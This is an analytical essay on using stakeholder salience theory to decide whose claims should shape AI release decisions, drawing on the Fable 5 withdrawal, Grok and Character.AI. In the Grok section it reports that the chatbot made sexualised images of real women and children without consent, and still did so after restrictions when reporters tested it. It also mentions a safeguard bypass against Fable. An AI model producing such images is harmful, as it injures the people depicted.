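# Stakeholder salience and the people affected by AI systems: whose claims should shape release decisions

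## The salience model and the decision to release an AI system

Stakeholder salience, a concept from management studies, is the degree to which an organisation's managers give priority to one party's claim over competing claims. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) defined it this way in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, where they tried to explain why managers respond to some of the people around a company and not to others. Their cases came from oil, car making and the post office.

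Companies that build AI systems now face the same shortage of attention. Suppose a developer, meaning the company that builds a model and decides on its release, is a few weeks from launching an image generator. The generator will affect the people who use it, the illustrators who lose commissions to it, the people whose photographs strangers feed into it, and the people who live beside the data centre that runs it. All of them are affected parties, meaning people whose interests the system can help or harm whether or not they use it. Nobody at the company can give them all equal attention before the launch, so the developer has to decide whose claims to weigh and whose should come first when two conflict.

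### What a release decision settles

A release decision covers whether, when, to whom, in what form and with what restrictions a developer makes a system available, as well as any later choice to withdraw it. Developers have more options than "open" and "closed", though public debate tends to reduce the choice to those two. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access.

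The most closed option is for the developer to keep the system to itself, and outsiders may not know it exists. Next is staged release, in which the developer releases the system in steps and studies possible harms in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first. With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and people use it through an app or a web page. With API (application programming interface) access, outside programmers send requests to the model from their own software. A downloadable release provides the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a fully open release adds the training data and the other components. Unlike the other options, staged release is a schedule, so a developer can combine it with any of them.

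In practice, these options differ in how much the developer can still do after release. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and cut off one user or all of them. People who have the weights can remove the content filters, and the developer will struggle to track what they do next. This is one reason to start with a small release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual release that begins with a few selected deployers, the companies that put a model to use, so that the developer can update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. Such plans can fail if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later.

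A developer can also release a system without some of its capabilities, for example by launching the image generator without the feature that edits photographs of real people. Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a limited version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to a small group because of cybersecurity fears, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

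Both models were withdrawn within days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls, legal limits on giving foreigners access to a technology, and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a group of approved customers, which ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put at roughly 20. On the same day the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group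 of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as reported in O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. These restrictions would not have worked on a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

The June orders also bear on who makes release decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the best-known release schemes, including Solaiman's, treat release as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposes that regulating bodies administer the tiers of access instead. Governments can clearly compel a developer to act, but the developer usually still makes the first choice, before most of the affected parties have heard of the system.

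People may be unable to use an AI system even after it is released. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release from access, by which they mean the money, equipment and skill people need to use an available system. For example, anyone could download the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. People can also be harmed by a system they have never used. Solaiman and colleagues therefore count the members of society affected by a system's outputs among the stakeholders in its release, and give the example of apps built on image generators that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent.

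### Who counts as a stakeholder

R. Edward Freeman's 1984 definition is the usual starting point. It describes a stakeholder in an organisation as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" the pursuit of its objectives. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) traced the wording to a one-week course that he and James Emshoff prepared for AT&T executives in the late 1970s. They wrote it from the viewpoint of senior management. If a group could affect the firm, "or be affected by it, and reciprocate", managers needed an explicit strategy for dealing with that group.

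Freeman's definition does not include the words about reciprocating. Mitchell and colleagues read it as not requiring an effect in both directions, so a person whom a company harms is a stakeholder even if she can do nothing in return. This is an advantage when applying the definition to AI, because it includes a woman whose former partner uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of her, even though she has no contract with the developer and no power over it.

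Mitchell and colleagues remark that the definition leaves the field open to "virtually anyone", since it excludes only those who can neither affect the firm nor be affected by it. For a widely used language model, the stakeholders would include job applicants whose letters a recruiter runs through it and pupils whose classmates use it for homework. A release team that listed every stakeholder would have a very long list and still not know whom to contact first.

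Other scholars had tried to shorten the list, and the 1997 paper collects more than two dozen definitions from between 1963 and 1995. One of the oldest, from a Stanford Research Institute memo, includes only the groups without whose support the organisation would cease to exist. For an AI developer, that means investors, paying customers and the suppliers of chips and computing power, but not the woman in the picture. A 1994 definition by Max Clarkson does include her, because it covers anyone who bears a risk because of the firm, willingly or not. But a regulator with nothing of its own to lose is hard to place under that definition, even though it may be able to stop the release.

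Mitchell and colleagues thought the narrow definitions of a stakeholder went wrong by looking for one decisive property, most often some form of legitimate claim. They preferred to start with Freeman's broad definition, to avoid excluding anyone arbitrarily, and then sort the stakeholders.

### Three attributes and seven classes

The sorting uses three attributes.

A party has power if it can get the developer to do something the developer would not otherwise have done. This power can rest on force or restraint, on money and goods, or on prestige and public esteem.

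Legitimacy is a shared perception that a party's actions are desirable or proper by some social standard. The paper takes this definition from the sociologist Mark Suchman, and scholars disagree about whether it is the right one.

Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. A claim is urgent only if the claimant finds delay unacceptable and the matter is highly important to them.

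The paper separates power from legitimacy because earlier writers had often assumed that the two go together. Minority shareholders in a closely held company have a legitimate claim but may have no influence. Corporate raiders have plenty of influence, though the managers they threaten see them as illegitimate.

If each attribute is either present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Seven are classes of stakeholder, and the eighth describes a party that has none of the three attributes and so is not a stakeholder. The AI-related parties in the last column are only initial illustrations, and any of them would move to another row if managers thought it had different attributes.

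| Class | Attributes managers perceive | Predicted salience | Example in the 1997 paper | AI-related illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Someone with a lot of money to spend | A celebrity with millions of followers who has taken no interest in the developer |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A soup kitchen that receives company donations | A school to which the developer gives free access |
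| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone picketer who blames a chemical firm for the coming end of the world | A lone protester at the developer's door whom the managers take for a crank |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Owners and large creditors with seats on the board | The cloud company that backs the developer, in an ordinary week |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | Alaskan residents after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | The woman whose former partner makes a sexual picture of her with the image generator |
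| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | General Motors workers who welded drink cans to engine blocks in protest | A hacker who holds stolen weights and threatens to publish them |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High | Shareholders of IBM and General Motors in 1993, after the stock fell | The US government on 12 June 2026, in its dealings with Anthropic |
| Non-stakeholder | None | None | None given | A potter who does not use the model and whose trade it does not touch |

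The paper likens demanding stakeholders to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" of managers, and its example is a picketer whose sign announces the end of the world. Managers at an AI company who had that example in mind would put anyone with a placard about human extinction in the bottom tier, whatever the merits of the argument. The table's row for demanding stakeholders records only how managers see them.

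The US government's place in the table also depends on a judgement about legitimacy. Anthropic said at the time, as ABC News reported, that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process, and that this order did not meet that standard. The company therefore accepted the government's authority but disputed how it had been used. If its managers had also rejected that authority, the government would count as a dangerous stakeholder under the salience model, alongside the hacker, and Anthropic would still have had to take its AI models down.

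The non-stakeholder row includes some people whom Freeman's definition would count as stakeholders. An example is someone who is slightly inconvenienced by a release, has not complained, and is not regarded by anyone as entitled to anything. On the 1997 model, this person has no power, legitimacy or urgency, and so is not a stakeholder, or at most a potential one.

The paper's central prediction, which it calls Proposition 1, is that a party's salience rises with the number of attributes that managers perceive it to have. Write *p*, *l* and *u* for power, legitimacy and urgency, and give each the value 1 if the managers perceive it and 0 if they do not. Salience then goes up with the sum *p* + *l* + *u*. Three subsidiary propositions fix the steps:

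- With one attribute, salience is low. Managers who are short of time may do nothing about such parties and may not even recognise that they exist. The paper calls these stakeholders latent.
- With two, it is moderate. The party now expects something and takes an active stance, and the firm becomes more responsive. These are the expectant stakeholders.
- With three, it is high, and managers have what the paper calls "a clear and immediate mandate" to put the claim first.

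Adding up the attributes treats them as interchangeable, so the cloud company and the woman in the picture both score two, though the paper does not describe them as equals. Firms make permanent arrangements for dominant stakeholders, such as board seats, an investor relations office and a personnel department. A dependent stakeholder has to rely on the managers' own values or on a more powerful party taking up the claim. The paper calls the second route guardianship, and the Alaskan residents needed the state government and the courts to act as guardians before Exxon had to satisfy them. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that "present or absent" is a simplification, since each attribute comes in degrees.

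### How the attributes shift and how managers misread them

A party's place in the table can change, sometimes within hours. The paper's longest example is the African National Congress (ANC), as seen by the multinational companies that operated in South Africa under apartheid. The ANC began as a demanding stakeholder, with an urgent claim that the ruling order did not recognise and that it had no power to press. It became a dangerous stakeholder when it turned to coercion, then a dependent one when it gave up coercion as opinion abroad came to accept its claim. It became a definitive stakeholder when it gained the support of investors, who had power over the companies.

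At the start of June 2026, the US government had power and legitimacy and lacked only urgency. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. The government's claim could still wait at that point. Its directive to Anthropic on 12 June added urgency, and the lifting of the controls on 30 June removed most of it. The government's legal powers were presumably much the same throughout.

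The attributes are also matters of perception. The paper describes each as a "constructed reality" about which claimants, managers and onlookers can disagree or be wrong. Managers decide who gets attention based on their own perceptions, and they can lose their jobs over a mistake. In 1993 the shareholders of IBM, General Motors, Kodak, Westinghouse and American Express saw their stock fall, decided that the managers were not serving them, and had those managers removed.

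Anthropic and the government disagreed in this way over how serious the matter was. The company believed the order stemmed from a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. It said in its 12 June statement that it had reviewed a demonstration and seen "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could also find. That opinion did not make the government's claim less urgent in the salience model's sense, because urgency depends on whether the claimant will tolerate delay, and the government would not.

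Perception also varies between managers. According to the paper, their values and their habits in scanning the world outside the firm are likely to affect how they rank stakeholders. Two developers with identical image generators and the same affected parties could therefore rank those parties differently if one release team had spent years on child safety and the other had come up through sales.

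Finally, a party can have an attribute without knowing it, or know it and not act on it. The paper gives the example of people living near a nuclear power plant that is about to melt down. They have a serious claim on the plant's operators, but they will not press it if nobody has told them what is happening. This may be common with image generators, because a picture can circulate for weeks before the person in it finds out. Until then she sends no complaint, and the managers have no particular person to respond to. Power can also go unused. A developer's customers might be able to force a change by leaving together, but if they do not realise this, or choose not to try, the model predicts that managers will not give them high priority because of that power.

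### Who should count and who does

The 1997 paper opens by asking who a firm's stakeholders are and whom managers actually pay attention to. It assigns the first question, which it calls identification, to a normative theory that explains why managers should consider certain parties. It assigns the second to a descriptive theory, the theory of salience, which states the conditions under which managers do consider them.

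The salience model uses power, legitimacy and urgency both to identify stakeholders and to explain how much attention they get. A party belongs to the field of "entities to whom managers should pay attention" if it has at least one of these attributes, or if others attribute at least one to it. Mitchell and colleagues call this a normative assumption. The more of the attributes managers perceive in a party, the more attention the model predicts they will give it. Mitchell and colleagues say they "do not argue that managers should pay attention to" one class or another. They claim only that managers do, because of their goals or perceptions. Freeman had not separated normative from descriptive claims in this way. In 2004 he wrote that he had never been interested in whether he was describing how companies act, prescribing how they should act, or predicting what would follow if they did. He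 thought he was doing all three, and that any good theory should.

In the image generator case, identification and salience are separate questions. The woman in the picture is a stakeholder because her claim is legitimate and urgent, even though she has no power over the company. Salience concerns which claim managers put first, for example when her email reaches the support inbox on the same morning that the chief executive has a regulator's letter with a deadline. If the managers perceive three attributes in the regulator and two in her, the model predicts that they will answer the letter first. The model does not cover whether they should, since the paper leaves to later work the question of how managers "can and should respond" to each type of stakeholder.

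## Can a theory of managers' attention say whom a developer ought to weigh?

A release team that has sorted its stakeholders into the seven classes may be tempted to treat the result as a list of priorities. The regulator scores three and the woman in the picture scores two, so the regulator's claim gets more weight in the decision. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

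1. The developer's managers perceive more attributes in the regulator than in the woman.
2. The more attributes managers perceive in a party, the more priority they give it.
3. So the managers will give the regulator priority over her.
4. Managers ought to give each party the priority that they in fact give it.
5. So the developer ought to give the regulator's claim more weight than hers.

Researchers can test premise 2 by studying managers, and many have, but no study of managers could establish premise 4. Premise 4 is also hard to believe as stated, because it implies that managers never get their priorities wrong. A more careful version would be that the features of a party that attract managers' attention also entitle the party to that attention.

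Mitchell and colleagues assert neither version, because their theory of salience only describes what managers do. If managers want to launch on time, their ranking of stakeholders shows who matters to the launch date.

Their one normative assumption, that a party with at least one attribute should get some attention, cannot replace premise 4, because it gives no reason to prefer one party that meets this threshold to another. Attending to someone is also different from weighing their claim, which means treating it as a reason for or against a release option. A hacker with stolen model weights deserves the security team's full attention, but his wish for a ransom is not a reason to pay it.

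The paper's subtitle, *Defining the Principle of Who and What Really Counts*, makes it easy to confuse the stakeholders managers attend to with those they ought to weigh. The range of uses that Mitchell and colleagues describe for a full list of stakeholders adds to the confusion. Managers might want one to balance everyone's interests fairly, or for damage control, winning friends or "doing in" the competition. A developer could draw up the same list to find out whom its image generator will hurt or which critics it needs to placate.

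### Two claimants who differ only in power

A television presenter with four million followers and a school cook write to the developer of an image generator on the same morning. Each woman's former partner has used the generator to make a sexual picture of her. The pictures are equally explicit and have reached about the same number of people. Both women want the company to switch off the feature that edits photographs of real people until it can block such requests.

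The managers see both claims as legitimate and urgent, but they see only the presenter as powerful, because she could damage the company's reputation in an evening. Her score is therefore *p* + *l* + *u* = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the cook's is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The model predicts high salience for the presenter and moderate salience for the cook.

That is a believable prediction about a busy company, but it would be bad advice. Both women are asking for the same thing on the same grounds, and they differ only in what they can do to the company if it refuses.

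The example holds severity constant because a difference in severity could justify treating the two claims differently, regardless of power. Severity means how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how far anyone can undo it. In many real cases the presenter will stand to suffer more, because more people will look for a sexual picture of a celebrity.

A better reply is that the model should rank claims instead of people. *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reports that Eesley and Lenox argued in 2006 for assessing claimants and their claims separately. Greenpeace, for example, might have more or less standing with a company than its demand for action on global warming does. On this approach, the developer could rate the two women's claims the same and record separately that the presenter is the more powerful claimant.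 This would stop her fame from affecting how the developer judges her claim. The developer would still have to decide which rating should govern the release, and the salience model has no rule for that.

A difference in one of the other attributes could justify treating the two requests differently. There would be good reason to do so if the presenter had made her story up, or to deal with the cook's email first if her former partner were about to send her picture to every parent at the school. The presenter's power is not a good reason to treat the requests differently, and some would argue that the cook's lack of power is a reason to give her claim more weight.

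### Why a conscientious developer still has to watch the powerful

Mitchell and colleagues included power because they thought the search for legitimate claims, though necessary, could be "a powerful blinder" to the effects of power and urgency. Some parties with no legitimate claim can still affect the firm, "and thus affect the interests of those who do have legitimate claims". Managers who ignore these parties may lose the ability to do right by anyone.

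This can easily happen in a release decision. A developer might want to delay its image generator for three weeks while its engineers build a filter against sexual pictures of real people. Its main investor wants the launch to go ahead on time and can withhold the next payment, which would cover the engineers' wages. If the release team thinks only about the people in the pictures and never calls the investor, it could end up with no filter, so it should take the investor seriously for the sake of those people.

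The example shows that power limits what a developer can do. It does not show that powerful parties are entitled to more. The distinction is easier to see with some notation. Let *A* be the set of release options that the developer could actually carry out. For each option *a* in *A*, let *b*ᵢ(*a*) be how well that option meets party *i*'s claim, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight that the claim deserves. Ignoring claims that nobody should trade off against others, a developer that wants to act well picks the option in *A* with the largest total

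Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *b*ᵢ(*a*).

The investor may remove the three-week delay from *A* by threatening to withhold money. That threat is no reason to raise the investor's own *w*. The investor may well have a legitimate claim, for instance under a contract, but would have it even without the means to enforce it.

If the developer sees the investor's threat as an obstacle, it has a reason to look for a way around it, such as finding a second investor to pay the engineers. It has no such reason if it thinks that power adds weight to the investor's wish to launch on time, because on that view the wish deserves to prevail.

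Anthropic's position on 12 June 2026 is an example of this kind of power. Its American customers' claims to the service they were using were as valid as they had been that morning, but the government's order left the company no practical way to honour them.

A manager can easily abuse the argument from constraint by announcing that the investors would never accept a delay when nobody has asked them. A release team that relies on the argument should therefore be able to name the party that would block an option, explain how that party would block it, and show what the team did to find out.

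### Two proposals for changing the model

Neville, Bell and Whitwell proposed a revision in 2011 that keeps the salience model but changes its parts.

Their first change concerns urgency. In the 1997 model, an urgent demand is enough on its own to make someone a stakeholder, so the lone picketer counts as one. Neville, Bell and Whitwell hold that power and legitimacy identify stakeholders and that urgency does not. They accept that urgency makes the model dynamic, since an existing stakeholder can gain priority when its claim becomes pressing.

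Eesley and Lenox reached a similar view with a different argument. They treated a party's own urgency as its willingness to use its power, which would make it part of power, and thought only the urgency of the claim mattered. Khurram and colleagues disagree slightly with both positions. They think the urgency of the party and of the claim both matter and are hard to separate, since a claimant shows how urgent a claim is by persisting and putting resources into it.

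The change to legitimacy matters more for release decisions. The 1997 paper relies on Suchman's account of legitimacy, which includes a pragmatic kind, where people accept a party as legitimate because they get something from it. Neville, Bell and Whitwell object that this is hard to distinguish from power over resources. If the developer's managers regard a cloud company as legitimate because it supplies their computing, and as powerful because it could stop supplying it, they are counting one fact twice. The revised model therefore relies mainly on the moral legitimacy of the claim.

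Suchman used "moral legitimacy" to mean people's judgement of whether something is right, and such judgements can be mistaken. A developer that wants to know what it ought to do needs a stronger sense of the term, in which a claim is legitimate if it is morally justified, whether or not managers or society recognise it.

The third change replaces yes-or-no attributes with degrees, so that salience rises as a party has more of each.

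These changes improve the model, but they do not help the school cook. Her claim is as morally legitimate and urgent as the presenter's, but the presenter has more power and so still ranks higher. Because the revised model treats power as a matter of degree, each extra million followers increases the presenter's lead. The model is still an account of how managers set priorities, although a developer could use its moral component alone to decide how much a claim should weigh.

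Derry went further in 2012 and urged organisational theorists to stop trying to work out who "really counts". Derry objected that asking this puts managers at the centre and lets their outlook define who has a legitimate stake. Derry had in mind workplaces at the margins of the economy, where employees have few rights and little protection. The paper also argued that researchers share responsibility for the effects of the models they produce.

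An AI company could have such workplaces in its own supply chain. A subcontractor abroad, for example, might have staff look at violent images all day so that the developer can train its safety filter. A researcher who starts with what the developer's managers perceive will find these workers only if one of the managers has thought of them. Starting with the workers would lead the researcher to ask how the release schedule affects their hours and who could change it. Adding a fourth attribute to the model would not lead a researcher to those questions.

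Derry's criticism of the point of view is persuasive­, but the developer still has a launch date and a limited number of engineers.

Even if nobody openly asks whose claim should come first, the team will still decide through what it fixes before launch and what it leaves for later. Derry's objection is a stronger argument for changing who does the ranking, and from where. Tashman and Raelin took a step in that direction in 2013. They proposed, as Khurram and colleagues describe it, that salience should depend on the perceptions of managers, the stakeholder and other stakeholders, and on institutional expectations and very general moral norms.

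### How well the model predicts what managers do

The evidence for premise 2, that managers give more priority to parties in whom they perceive more attributes, is fairly good. *Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999), an early test, found strong support for the link between attributes and salience in data from the chief executives of 80 large US firms. Two of the model's three inventors helped to run the study. One weakness is that the chief executives supplied the data on both attributes and salience. An executive who already puts customers first may describe them as powerful and legitimate for that reason.

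Agle and colleagues also found no support for a link between salience and financial performance, though with 80 firms they could have missed a small effect. More than two decades after the model appeared, Gamache, Neville and colleagues (2020) still described the relationship between stakeholder strategy and performance as "tenuous and uncertain". Evidence that firms do better when they respond to the most salient parties could have been used to defend premise 4, on the grounds that managers ought to do what makes the firm succeed. But it would have shown only what is good for the firm. Agle and colleagues concluded from their results that the field needed to keep developing normative theory.

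Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the study with managers of small businesses. Their findings partly matched the original results.

*A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers* (Parent and Deephouse, 2007) compared the organising committees of two large sporting events, the 1999 Pan American Games and the 2001 Games of La Francophonie. The evidence came mainly from interviews with managers at three levels of seniority. Parties with more attributes were again more salient. Power had the largest effect, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. Khurram and colleagues add that power over money and goods mattered more than force or prestige.

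Most of the stakeholders in the two committees were definitive, dominant or dormant, all types that have power. The other types were rare, including dependent stakeholders, who have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. Perhaps the Games affected few such people, or perhaps they affected many and the managers did not notice them. Interviews with managers are a poor way to find out which.

Khurram and colleagues reviewed the wider literature from 1997 to 2017, keeping 57 of the more than 700 articles their search returned. Thirteen of these used surveys, case studies and archives to test the model's central prediction at a single point in time, and they broadly supported it. One was Boesso and Kumar's *An investigation of stakeholder prioritization and engagement* (2009), which drew on 244 managers in Italy and the United States. Another 14 looked at change over time, but the reviewers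 found only one study that tested the relationship between attributes and salience as it changed.

Researchers disagree about which attribute matters most. Agle and colleagues found that urgency was among the best predictors of salience, while Parent and Deephouse put power first. Khurram and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on the kind of organisation, since charities and profit-making companies follow different norms. These studies covered large corporations, utilities and sporting events, among others, but not AI developers, so we can only guess which attribute dominates inside an AI company. Still, the general pattern has held in enough settings that a developer should expect it to apply to its own staff.

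Wood, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) reviewed their model's influence in *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years*. They sorted the contributions of the most influential later papers, compared the issues of 1997 with those at the time of writing, and traced the field's development with a network method called main path analysis. They still describe the task as explaining how managers identify stakeholders and assess their salience. Twenty years of work on that task have made premise 2 more credible without changing the case for premise 4.

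### What happens when a developer trusts its own sense of who matters

The better the model predicts whom managers pay attention to, the more a developer should worry about following its own instincts. If its managers resemble those in the studies, they will tend to put the presenter ahead of the cook, and will probably see this as ordinary good judgement.

The order will also depend on who attends the release meeting. Parent and Deephouse found that a manager's rank and role affected which stakeholders the manager identified and how salient they seemed. At an AI company, support staff may read emails from people in sexual pictures every day while executives spend the week with investors. A meeting of executives alone could produce a different list from one that included support staff, even though the same people stand to be harmed.

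A developer should not assume that well-meaning executives and staff will correct for power by themselves, because the evidence on managers' values is mixed. Agle and colleagues tested seven values, some concerned with oneself and some with others, and Khurram and colleagues report that these had no effect on how strongly stakeholders' attributes translated into salience. The original study did find some links among the chief executives' values, salience and the firms' social performance. Gifford, in a 2010 study of shareholders' dealings with companies, concluded that managers' values were an important factor.

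According to Khurram and colleagues, Harvey and Schaefer's 2001 research on British water and electricity companies found that parties in whom managers saw none of the attributes were less likely to make claims on the company. If the same holds for AI, a developer that overlooks a group will hear less from it and may mistake its silence for a lack of complaints.

Even a party that gets a response may not get what it needs. Mattingly found in 2007 that firms communicated with stakeholders who had urgent claims but cooperated more with those who had power and legitimacy. The company could send the cook a prompt and sympathetic reply and still leave the photo-editing feature on.

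Researchers know little about how often managers misjudge stakeholders, a subject Khurram and colleagues call largely ignored. They suggest two likely sources of error from psychology. People tend to see the members of a category as more alike than they are, and to see what they expect to see. A release team might, for example, group all illustrators as "artists", hear from one who enjoys using the image generator, and conclude that artists are happy with it. Khurram and colleagues propose studying how such mistakes arise through experiments in which managers handle invented cases with uneven access to information.

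A developer can still use the salience model to check its own judgment. Before a release meeting, the team could list the claims in the order it is inclined to address them, then remove power from the scoring and see whose rank changes. The cook would then rank equally with the presenter. The team could separately ask what each powerful party can block, and whether there is a way around it.

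## Power: who can change a release, and who needs someone else to do it

A release team has to know who has power over the company, and what kind, before it can take power out of its scoring. Mitchell and colleagues take their three kinds of power from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called power coercive when it rests on force, utilitarian when it rests on money or goods, and normative when it rests on prestige or esteem.

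| Kind of power | Who has it over an AI developer | How it can change a release |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Governments, courts, regulators; a hacker with stolen weights | An order to suspend a model or block a website; a threat to publish |
| Utilitarian | Investors, cloud and chip suppliers, app stores, large customers, engineers with rare skills | A withheld payment, a cancelled contract, a resignation |
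| Normative | Journalists, celebrities, well-known researchers, campaign groups, users who complain together | Bad publicity, or a loss of standing that makes hiring and selling harder |

One act can draw on more than one kind of power. Mitchell and colleagues count a sacked worker's lawsuit as utilitarian power, since the firm could lose money, but a court that orders a company to switch off a feature uses coercive power. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has both kinds. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

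The table leaves out the woman in the picture, the child who talks to a chatbot every night and the family living beside a data centre's generators. In principle none of them is quite powerless, because each could hire a lawyer, write to a newspaper or cancel a subscription. But a company with millions of users will not notice one cancellation. People in abusive pictures also find it hard to act as a group, since they do not know one another and some do not know the pictures exist.

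### What happened after the *Exxon Valdez*

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Mitchell and colleagues count the local residents, sea mammals, birds and surrounding ecosystem as dependent stakeholders. The state government and the courts acted as guardians and supplied the power that these parties lacked, which raised the score of their claims from 2 to 3.

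The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) complicates this account. Exxon agreed in 1991 to pay the federal government and Alaska at least $900 million towards restoring natural resources. It paid another $303 million in voluntary settlements with fishermen, property owners and others, but because it faced so much litigation, those payments are weak evidence of what its managers would have done unprompted. Thousands of residents sued Exxon themselves, and a jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. Exxon appealed, and the Supreme Court cut the award to about $507 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill. Wildlife cannot sue, yet the settlement to restore natural resources came 17 years before that ruling.

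A guardian can thus succeed with the part of a claim that falls within its own job and leave the rest unaddressed, and it can take a very long time. Both problems also occur with AI, where a model can reach millions of people in its first week.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is built into Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or posing them sexually. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported two separate estimates that Grok had made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

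Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, was among the first to complain publicly. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), she posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw people asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed the chatbot would refuse, but it complied. By 3 January, Fatimah (2026) was describing a "deluge of complaints" in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.

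Regulators quickly stepped in as guardians. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the UK's privacy regulator had also contacted X and xAI by 7 January, after receiving complaints. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reported that xAI said late on 14 January it had restricted image editing for all Grok users. That was 13 days after Yukari saw the requests and nine days after Ofcom's first contact. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) followed on 16 January.

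This is about as fast as guardianship works, and the timing makes it hard to believe that xAI would have acted so soon without pressure. But coercive and normative power were applied at the same time, so the timing does not show which guardian mattered. Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok altogether, several regulators were asking questions in the same week, and newspapers around the world were covering the story.

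The change was also partial. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions in two rounds, the second on 27 and 28 January. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the reporters said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) found such pictures still on the service.

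Ofcom's inquiry has moved much more slowly than its first letters. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists a behavioural audit of X and Grok, announced in February, among the inquiry's steps. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October and had still made no finding. The European Commission's own investigation, opened on 26 January, was also unresolved in early December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) called it a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

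Some of the delay comes from giving a company the fair process it is entitled to. The limits on these guardians' powers are a bigger problem for the people in the pictures. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. The Act also protects people in Britain from what they might see, but does not require a platform to restrict what people elsewhere see. A woman in Rio benefits somewhat if a British regulator's pressure leads to a worldwide change, but the regulator does not act on her behalf. X's extra restrictions in January applied only in places "where such content is illegal", so a person's protection depended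 partly on which governments had outlawed it.

Before the guardians intervened, the people in the pictures could rely only on the company's own values. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok.

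The guardians were at least dealing with a hosted system. If xAI had published the image editor's weights, it could have changed much less.

### Children on Character.AI and ChatGPT

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The company announced new safety measures the same week, including messages that direct users to a crisis line. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and the company introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers that month. On 29 October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, starting on 25 November.

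The small changes came within days of the first suit, but the large one took 13 months. Garcia was her son's guardian in the everyday sense, but she had no more power over the company than he had and had to rely on the court's. By the time of the ban, a federal judge had allowed most of her case to proceed, and Texas's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, were also investigating. As with Grok, the company faced pressure from several sources at once, and it had its own reasons to fear a jury's decision.

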